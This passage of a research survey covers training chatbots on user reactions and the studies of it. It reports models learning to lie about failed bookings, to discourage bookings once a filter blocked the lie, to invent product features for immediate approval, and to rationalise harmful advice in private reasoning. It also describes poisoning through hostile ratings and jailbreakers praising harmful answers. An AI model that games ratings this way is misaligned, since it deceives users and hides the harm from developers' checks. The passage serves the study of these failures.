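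The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

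In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to say that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter missed many of these conversations, although it had access to the hidden errors and its instructions explained that concealing them was deceptive. Users still gave negative feedback whenever the model mentioned an error, so once the filter had blocked the obvious lie, the reply with the next highest reward was one that the filter didn't flag as harmful.

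Asking the model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering would not have been a reliable check either. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice there as good for the user, so a developer searching the reasoning for openly bad intentions would have found very few.

These experiments provide little evidence about slow influence, such as a change in someone's beliefs over several months. Williams and colleagues tried training on reactions to conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour was not much worse than with one or two steps. They expect better training methods to change that.

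### Users who rate too soon

Even a sensible user can give a misleading rating if asked for it before they know how the chatbot's advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this using a shop's chatbot. A simulated customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can choose among three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features, so the customer has to ask about them.

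The customer's true benefit, or utility, is −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product with the feature, it is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the feature and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

To produce training data, Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who consulted two chatbots and then chose the better service. In one version of the experiment, the customer chose straight after the shopping decision. In the other, the customer first learned whether the product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task and trained Llama-2-7B with two methods:

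| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the one feature they needed. A chatbot that persuaded every customer to buy nothing would have scored 0. The model trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim features that products didn't have, which pleased customers until they took the products home and found those features missing.

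Liang and colleagues then had 200 real people test two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person shopped for one product with one of the two chatbots and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
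| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of these chatbots were nearly equal, but the second ratings differed by more than a point. A company that used the first ratings to choose between the chatbots would have judged them equally good. The participants were paid and had an imaginary shopping list, which suggests that this problem affects both hired raters and live users. In either case, a company could reduce it by asking for ratings later.

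Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and for some advice it would be unethical to let people be harmed by following it, so the method uses a language model to simulate the outcome. The simulation can be inaccurate and still help, as long as the simulator isn't shown the chatbot's side of the conversation. An exaggerated claim then can't improve the simulated outcome, so training is less likely to reward exaggeration. When the small assistant's own model replaced the 70-billion-weight simulator, true utility under reward-model training was still 0.12.

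How far ahead the simulation must look depends on the decision. Suppose each step after the conversation brings the user a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is below 1. If the rater sees $N$ steps ahead, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

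With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for a rater who sees only the conversation, about 1.1 for one who also sees the next 20 steps, and about 0.05 for one who sees the next 50. A user can discover in one step that a television lacks 8K resolution, but judging advice about a career or an illness may take many more steps, which would give errors in the simulated outcomes more chances to accumulate.

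Training on immediate shopping ratings also had some effect on other tasks. On HaluEval, a test of recognising invented facts, Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings, and 58% after training on delayed ratings.

### Users who are polite about failure

People often thank an assistant out of courtesy even when it has failed, and a system that learns from their reactions may treat the thanks as approval. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how this affects models that update every night. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone.

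In each simulated "life", the model attempts 30 tasks a day. A judge picks out the good attempts, and at night the model trains to imitate them. The model also takes regular exams on tasks it never trains on. Kongsilp ran 127 of these lives, lasting from a few days to a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smaller model began with an exam score of about 13 out of 100.

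The first experiment compared five ways of choosing the lessons, with a simulated user who reacted plainly to the outcome:

| Who judges the attempts | What the judge uses | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | The true outcome | 63 |
| A fixed rule | The kind of reaction the user gave, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
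| Nobody | No training takes place | 14 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first. Those that couldn't see the user's words averaged 55 on day 7, but by day 14 every self-judging life had fallen below its day-7 score. Kongsilp then ran five year-long lives in which the model used the user's words to help judge itself. Their scores peaked at 52 around day 6, had returned to near their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. One life trained on true outcomes finished the year at 61. Three other ways of storing what the model learned, meant to protect earlier lessons, didn't prevent the decline.

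Kongsilp also trained a separate model to interpret users' reactions. This model stayed fixed during a life, so the learning model could not influence its interpretations. The first version worked fairly well with the plain users. Kongsilp then introduced more varied users, who might complain, reply vaguely, leave silently or politely give up.

With these users and a second version of the reader, three of five lives collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after one night. Each had trained on one to three conversations in which the assistant bought nothing and the customer thanked it for trying. The reader had given one of these farewells the top score, with 92% confidence. The scores collapsed because the models had learned little in WebShop beyond completing a purchase, and after training on attempts that ended without one, they mostly stopped buying.

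A third version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of the five lives that used the third version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes.

By day 60, however, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. The cautious reader accepted only about two lessons a day, while the judge that knew the outcome accepted about 20. Too few lessons may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the question open, since some earlier lives had done well for two weeks with even fewer. Limiting the judge that knew the outcome to two lessons a day would test this explanation.

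### Users who can't see the result

Reading users' reactions correctly doesn't help if the users are mistaken about what happened. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where a task succeeds only if the agent leaves the right information in a database. The simulated customers never see the database, and many sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule.

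The third reader correctly classified these customers as satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%.

Bad feedback can't explain all of that fall, because the same model trained only on true successes also got worse, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its successes came from airline tasks, so it practised those most and did worse on telecom tasks, which it never practised. With three lives per condition, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The effect of the feedback is clearest on the airline tasks, where models that learned from true outcomes finished at 35% and models that learned from customers' reactions finished at 2%.

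### One number for a bad set of lessons

Kongsilp pooled 97 of the 14-day WebShop lives to look for a pattern across the judges. Lives in which a larger share of the lessons were really failures tended to score lower on the final exam (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean no exceptions). The number of lessons mattered less.

That figure exaggerates how well the share of bad lessons predicts a collapse. A model that has already collapsed mostly fails, so bad performance also causes bad lessons. Part of the correlation comes from the lives judged by the true outcome, which had no bad lessons and all scored at least 60. Without those lives, the correlation was −0.61. Unlike most of the others, they also had no second attempts at failed tasks.

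The first night gives better evidence, because the models all started at about the same level. Of 20 WebShop lives that used a reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven collapsed, ending between 0 and 3, while none of the other 13 did.

These models were unusually fragile because a reader accepted at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson could dominate the update. A single polite customer isn't a concern for a company that trains on 100,000 ratings, but widespread politeness is, because errors that many users share don't average out.

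### Hostile users

A hired rater who wants to make a model worse can usually only pick the wrong one of two answers the developer supplies. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies that case. Live users also choose the question, which gives them some influence over what the model writes before they rate it.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what someone could achieve with only an ordinary user's prompts and ratings. They trained small open models on a mixture of normal and hostile feedback. When 200 of 2,000 examples were hostile, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 normal ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

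The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of all ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because hostile ratings all push in the same direction, while most normal ratings concern other subjects and don't cancel them. The models' general knowledge scores barely changed, so a routine check of ability wouldn't have revealed the attack.

Hostile examples had much less effect on the model's answers to open questions, which gave no options to choose from. In most of the experiments, the model did not repeat the false claims in these answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile, it did so only 16% of the time. Insecure programming was an exception, as 200 hostile examples in 2,000 led the model to write the insecure version in 60% of open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than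 to make it believe something new. Most of these results used KTO. With DPO, the reported effects were 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

A real attacker would probably need more ratings than these figures suggest. If a company trains on one rating in every 100 it receives, getting 100 hostile examples into the training data takes about 10,000 ratings. Companies may also have filters that outsiders can't test.

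Research on bought or shared preference data also finds that corrupting a small share of the data can be enough to change a model's behaviour. The survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which corrupting 5% of the data noticeably changed how favourably a model wrote about particular subjects. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that the usual test scores of a corrupted reward model give little sign of the attack. However, every attack failed below a certain amount of corrupted data, and teaching a model to be negative about a subject was generally harder than teaching it to be positive.

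There is less evidence about defences. *PoisonBench* (2024) compares training methods under an attack meant to make a model less helpful or less safe, and finds that identity preference optimisation (IPO) resisted it best. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies how to make DPO tolerate reversed choices. A method designed for reversed choices may work less well against users who also influence what the model writes.

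If an attack's success depends on the number of hostile ratings rather than their share, collecting more honest ratings is a poor defence. A company could instead limit how many ratings from one account, or on one narrow topic, it uses in training. That seems sensible, but Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and a determined attacker can get around the account limit by opening more accounts.

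### Are the simulated users realistic?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that simulated users do what researchers tell them to. If researchers tell a simulated user to reward a chatbot for encouraging gambling, it isn't surprising that training produces a chatbot that does so.

Williams and colleagues accept part of this. Their booking tool always fails, and users who follow harmful advice always have a good experience at first. But they set out to show that training on plausible ratings can produce manipulation, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that only a few real users have to resemble the simulated ones for the result to hold, and the experiment with 2% supports them. The model also learned behaviors the researchers hadn't programmed, such as treating vulnerable users differently and talking people out of booking after the filter blocked the lie.

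The 2% result still depends on vulnerable users rewarding bad advice very consistently. Real people are less consistent, and someone who enjoys being encouraged to drink one day may give the chatbot a thumbs-down the next. The model would then have a weaker pattern to learn from.

Williams and colleagues also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which real people, paid as evaluators, accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. They argue that live users should be easier to exploit than those evaluators, because the model knows more about its users. That may be right, but the evaluators were judging programs and answers to reading questions, not advice about their own lives.

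Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customers against real people. They asked 30 people to judge each of ten shopping scenarios and compared the majority's choice of shop with the simulator's. The two agreed in all ten, and the simulator's shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small test, because a simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. A majority vote also doesn't show how much individuals differ, and Williams's results depend on those differences.

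The experiment with 200 real shoppers is much stronger support because the main result no longer depends on simulated judgments. It also suggests that simulated customers' ratings may be too high. They gave chatbots trained on immediate ratings almost the highest possible score, while real shoppers gave such chatbots 3.74 out of 5. This comparison is rough because the two groups rated different models.

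Kongsilp's polite customers are harder to defend because Kongsilp chose how often they would behave in each way. When the assistant bought nothing, half gave up, 30% repeated the request and 20% said nothing. The third reader also had an advantage in the test on give-ups, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second reader fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the failures. The τ²-bench customers provide a more independent test because other researchers created them. The reader interpreted those customers correctly, but most of its lessons were still wrong.

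All of these experiments used models far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. It isn't clear how the results would change with stronger models, which might be better at recognising vulnerable people, while stronger filters might catch more of the models' harmful responses. In a real product, the size of the problem also depends on how often users reward harmful advice or thank an assistant for work that failed, which has to be measured in conversations with real people.

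## Studies of recorded conversations

The follow-up messages in chat logs come from real people with problems of their own, and researchers can study them without running a product.

### Star ratings and search words at eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reports an early comparison of deliberate ratings with ordinary behaviour. It used logs from eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish and let customers give each translation one to five stars. Customers had rated 69,412 titles. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of these again, and their ratings had no correlation with the customers' ratings. For example, customers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.7. Customers may have been rating the picture, the product or their purchase. The experts also agreed little with one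 another, so these titles seem hard for anyone to rate.

Training directly on the stars didn't improve the translations, and randomly shuffled stars gave the same result. Training only on five-star translations raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 28.4 to 34.4, but training on a random sample of the same size raised it to 34.2. Nearly all the gain came from seeing product titles rather than from the stars.

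The researchers had more success with searches. A customer typed a Spanish query, eBay translated it to find products, and the customer clicked on one of the translated titles. The researchers rewarded the model for using the customer's own words in the title. Someone who searches for "candado" (padlock) should see that word, not "cerradura" (lock). The titles contained 68% of the search words, compared with 63% for a model trained on the same data without this reward. BLEU rose by only 0.1. The click helped mainly because it came with a description of what the customer wanted, and follow-up messages to a chatbot often contain a similar description.

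### Finding feedback in a conversation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a message to their landlord about a broken boiler, and it writes a formal letter. The user's next four messages could each be feedback on the answer just before:

| Message | Type | What it suggests | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I meant a short text to my landlord about the boiler." | Rephrasing | The chatbot misjudged the format | The user changed their mind |
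| "It broke on Tuesday, not Thursday." | Correction | The chatbot got a fact wrong | The user mistyped the day earlier |
| "What does 'statutory duty' mean here?" | Request for clarification | The answer was unclear | The answer interested the user |
| "Perfect, thanks." | Praise | The answer was good | The user was being polite |

If the user then asks for a letter to an insurer, that is a new request and probably not feedback. Researchers usually have a language model read the conversation and label each follow-up. Their categories differ, and sometimes the same follow-up would get opposite labels in different studies. Liu and colleagues count a request for clarification as negative, because the answer lacked something. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive, because it shows the user is engaged.

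Estimates of how common feedback is also differ widely, even for the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, WildChat. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, divided all its user messages as follows:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% |
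| Praise | 1.25% |

Excluding first requests, about 38% of messages were feedback or praise. Peng and colleagues put the figure at 18%, with 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups. Those conversations were long, and feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Jin and colleagues classified 83% of user messages after the fifth turn as retries with feedback.

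Automatic labelling is also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had better results with the larger GPT-4o in *WildFeedback*. The model's agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for signs of satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between people.

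Praise is rare in all of the studies, so a developer who learns from users' follow-up messages learns mostly from complaints. Those messages also come only from people who chose to reply.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Most of this research uses two public collections of about a million conversations each. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs, and they used the models for everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena. According to Liu and colleagues, its conversations contain more odd or poorly defined requests, while WildChat's are longer and have more complex instructions.

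Because of this difference, praise means different things in the two collections. Liu and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate the quality of the prompts behind 1,000 praised answers from each collection. In WildChat, these prompts scored better than average, perhaps because people were pleased when the model handled a demanding task. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, they were the lowest-scoring group. Many came from people who were trying to get around the model's safety training and praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. In both collections, the prompts behind praised answers were also slightly more toxic than average.

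A developer who simply trains the model to make praised answers more likely could therefore weaken its safety training. Few of these users intend to poison the data, but their feedback could have a similar effect.

### Mixed results from training

For this reason, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They took answers that users had criticised and asked GPT-4o-mini to write better ones, either with the user's complaint or from scratch. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. As a baseline, they used KTO to make praised answers more probable and criticised ones less so. The results for training on WildChat were:

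| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

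Training that used the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, it did worse than training that ignored the complaints. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, since training on its new answers to random prompts also helped a lot.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts state clearly what the user wants. Training on complaints teaches a model to guess unstated wishes, which can make it follow clear instructions less closely. In the boiler example, it might learn to write a short text even when the user asked for a letter.

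Jin and colleagues at Meta were more optimistic. Their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two versions. In both, a language model first summarises each user's preferences from past conversations, for example that the user likes statistics.

In the first version, user-guided rewrites, the model revises an answer using the user's follow-up. The revision becomes the preferred answer for DPO and the original becomes the rejected one, with the user's profile added to the prompt. In the second version, user-based rewards, the model writes 64 answers to a request. A reward model scores them using the user's profile, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a pair. This version doesn't need a follow-up, but the user has not judged any of the 64 answers.

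The researchers tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the first column below, OpenAI's o3 model simulated how each of 100 WildChat users would choose between the new answer and ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard tests that do not take into account who is asking.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
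| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Rewards without a profile | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

User-guided rewrites raised the win rate by 19.5 points, but rewriting from scratch accounted for 13.8 of those points. On the standard tests, information about the user made almost no difference. Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained model 73% and 74% of the time, but did not compare these models with the versions that ignored users' feedback or profiles.

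The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. User-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with it, but only 2.5 without it. The filter used conventional reward models, so which users' complaints counted still depended on judgments about answers in general.

Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages in the training conversations but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones generated by Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs. A user's complaint might therefore be about a fault in ChatGPT's original answer that Llama's replacement didn't have.

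They also tested user-guided rewrites on mathematics, where average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users in this test pointed to a wrong step in a solution without correcting it. Human experts had already marked the wrong step for them, whereas a student asking for help with the same problem often wouldn't know which step was wrong.

### What an AI judge can miss

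Most of these results depend on an AI model judging which answer is better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that such judges often fail to detect the improvements that feedback produces.

Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised 1,000 criticised answers from real conversations, once with the user's feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it compared each model's two revisions without seeing the complaint.

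| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge chose the fixed answer when only feedback had led to a fix | 34% | 54% |

If these figures are right, a researcher who relied on the judge's preferences would wrongly conclude that the feedback made the answers worse.

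The figures for real conversations are less reliable, however. On 63 real examples, the automatic check agreed only weakly with a human annotator (kappa 0.24). If half the revisions were true fixes, the two would have agreed about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some of the "unfixed" answers that the judge preferred may therefore have been fine. The check also tests whether a revision did what the user requested, which favors revisions written with knowledge of that request.

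Don-Yehiya and colleagues got better evidence by planting errors in answers, such as a reversed condition in a program. On these answers, the check agreed with human judgment with a kappa of 0.81. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. When only the revision made with feedback was correct, the judge chose it 55% of the time.

The judge could usually recognise the errors, since it chose the intact original over a damaged answer at least 97% of the time. But revisions made without feedback contained more changes to style, and these seem to have distracted it from the remaining mistake. The judge also did worst on problems that a similar model couldn't fix unaided, which suggests that models have trouble recognising errors they can't repair.

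With the planted errors, the effect of feedback also depended on its wording. The smaller model's success rate rose from 49% to 81% with a correction, to 66% with feedback that identified the problem but gave no solution, and to 60% when the model was told only that the answer was wrong. A thumbs-down carries about as much information as telling the model that its answer was wrong, so a company that records only thumbs loses much of the information a written complaint could provide.

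Shi and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in 2024. They built 20,281 answer pairs from WildChat, using GPT-4o to summarise what a dissatisfied user wanted and write an answer to match. When GPT-4o then judged the pairs without the summary, it often preferred an answer that ignored those wishes. When it had the summary as a checklist, it chose the intended answer more than 70% of the time. This result is partly circular, because the same summary had guided the writing, but a judge without the summary has no information about what the user wanted.

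This casts doubt on the direct comparisons by Liu and colleagues. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model scored the answer written using the complaint higher than the one written from scratch only 19% of the time. That rose to 48% when the reward model was given the complaint, which is still no better than a tie. The poor WildBench scores are harder to explain this way, because they come from new questions that the complaints were not about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they only revised answers and did not train any models.

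Tests that don't need an AI judge can help here. One is IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used it to test a method that needs neither a reward model nor a stronger model to rewrite answers. The model reads the user's next message and recalculates how probable each token of the earlier answer should have been. The training signal for token $i$ is

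$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message, $y_i$ is the token and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of a word after "yes" from 0.6 to 0.03, the signal for that word is $\log 0.05$, or about −3, and training makes it less likely next time. The signal for "yes" itself can stay near zero. A thumbs-down would instead have counted against the whole answer.

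The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Scores rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval, which doesn't use an AI judge, and by 0.9 to 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, which does. One model became slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. Users' follow-up messages seem to contain useful information, but the gain measured without an AI judge is small.

### General corrections and personal wishes

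Even accurate feedback from one user may not apply to others. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The model should use that comment to revise the recipe, but it shouldn't be trained to give everyone vegan recipes. The researchers removed such cases before their experiment, which left 48% of the feedback. Their fix rates therefore describe only the feedback most suitable for general training.

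Users also want different things. Jin and colleagues profiled 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. A single default style will disappoint many of them, however much feedback a company collects.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to separate the two kinds of feedback. It splits each message into parts and sorts them into three groups. The first group covers things any good answer needed, such as the right day in the boiler message. The second covers wishes that suit only some situations, such as a friendlier tone, and the third contains nothing to learn from. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts fell into the first group, 43% into the second and 38% into the third.

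One small set of added weights, trained on the general corrections, changes the model's default answers. A second set, trained on the situational wishes, checks whether a finished answer needs adjusting. For the 14-billion-weight model Ministral 3, the full method raised IFEval scores by about 4 points and AlpacaEval scores by 2.5. Using both kinds of feedback to change the default answers gave scores about 2 points lower on each benchmark than the full method. This supports the idea that overgeneralised wishes contributed to the poor WildBench results.

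Li and colleagues also compared real users with simulated ones. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, backed by evidence and possible to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97% of tasks, but real users on only 50%. The gap was almost as large when the tasks were similar. A method that works well with cooperative simulated users may therefore learn much less from real ones.

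### Complaints about refusals

Even a clear complaint can be a bad guide for training. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 reactions from WildChat. They sorted the reactions into four levels of satisfaction and left out neutral ones. Another language model then found and corrected 572 complaints about justified refusals, such as a user objecting when the chatbot declined a dangerous request. These made up about 0.3% of the data.

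Without that correction, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90% to 29%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless question rose from 72% to 97%. A few hundred labels changed the balance between refusing too little and refusing too much. Liu and colleagues had found that refusals made up under 3% of answers, but complaints about them can still do harm.

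WildReward compared well with reward models trained on conventional preference pairs. It scored 70% on a test designed to catch reward models that favour style over correctness, while the best conventional model scored 63%, but it did worse on some other tests. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users improved it, and Jin and colleagues also found that data from 1,268 users was better than data from ten. This gives a company with live users an advantage over one with a few dozen raters, even if it trains on no more feedback.

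### Reactions to answers nobody has seen

A log contains users' reactions only to the answers they received. If a retrained model writes a short text to a user's landlord on the first attempt, the log doesn't show whether the user would be pleased or ask for something longer. A reward model can predict the reaction, but it learned from reactions to the old answers.

Peng and colleagues used the WildReward reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two ways. When Llama wrote new answers throughout training, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When it learned from answers collected in advance, its score rose only to 58.6. In both cases, the reward model was based on users' reactions to ChatGPT rather than to Llama.

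Training on logs, unlike live training, lets a company test the new model before any customer sees it. That was one reason Kreutzer and colleagues used logs at eBay. But the company eventually has to show the model to users to find out what they think of it.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained a code-completion model on data from its use. When a programmer asked for a completion, the system later recorded the code that ended up in that place, whether the programmer had accepted the suggestion, edited it or typed something else. The researchers filtered and trimmed these records, then trained the model to produce the recorded code directly. Over five months of this training, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's programmers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users.

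These are before-and-after figures with no reported randomised comparison, so other changes to the product or its users may have contributed. As with GitHub's suggestions, the amount of help did not rise as much as the acceptance rate. The model's share of all code from Tencent's programmers rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%.

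## Live experiments with reactions from chatbot users

In 2019, Facebook researchers began experimenting with chatbots that learn from the people they talk to. The company, now called Meta, later ran the clearest public test of training a widely used assistant on its users' reactions.

### Early chatbots that learned after release

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a small-talk chatbot that estimated from each message whether the other person was satisfied. If the person seemed satisfied, the chatbot learned to imitate their message; otherwise it apologised, asked what it should have said, and trained on the answer. In tests of picking the right reply from 20 options, adding 120,000 examples collected this way raised accuracy from 30% to 40% when the chatbot began with 20,000 ordinary training examples, but only from 44.7% to 46.3%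 when it began with 131,000.

Corrections were about three times as valuable per example as messages to imitate. Getting fresher corrections by retraining the chatbot halfway through collection also helped a little, adding 0.4 percentage points. But the users were paid crowdworkers, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the public would behave.

Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for a thumbs-down from a menu (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Xu, Ju and colleagues used the feedback to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). Users had reacted to about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages.

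Xu and colleagues also compared users' reactions with crowdworkers' labels as training data for a reward model. A model trained on about 94,000 user reactions was 80.7% accurate, while one trained on only 23,000 crowdworker labels was 88.8% accurate. Training on both, after removing some unreliable users, gave 89.2%. Crowdworkers had also labelled the test messages, so part of the gap may reflect different standards between users and crowdworkers rather than careless users.

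Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Among live users, the thumbs-up rate rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages and the thumbs-down rate fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. The live figures come from only 957 conversations, and the fall in thumbs-down could easily be due to chance.

### Hostile users

About 30% of BlenderBot 3's users tried to provoke it or sent it toxic messages. A small advertising campaign before the launch had attracted much less hostility, and Xu and colleagues think press and social media attention contributed to the increase. A quiet preview may therefore attract quite different people from a public release.

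Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to learn from feedback when some users are hostile. They used labels from simulated users to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. The classifier misclassified 4% of test messages when the users were honest, and 31% when half of them gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The filter identified labels that looked wrong by using models trained on other parts of the same contaminated data. Removing those labels reduced the error rate to 19%. Also removing every user whose labels often looked wrong reduced it to 12%, because someone who mislabels one message on purpose will probably do it again. The method failed against users who wrote only unsafe messages and labelled them all safe, raising the error rate from 21% to 28%.

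On real BlenderBot feedback, removing unreliable users raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. One reason may be that many people who were rude to the chatbot still rated its messages honestly.

### Rewarding engagement at Chai

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports randomised tests on the app. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model chose one. The researchers trained the reward model on users' behaviour but kept the chatbot's weights fixed.

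In a 30-day test with new users, they compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
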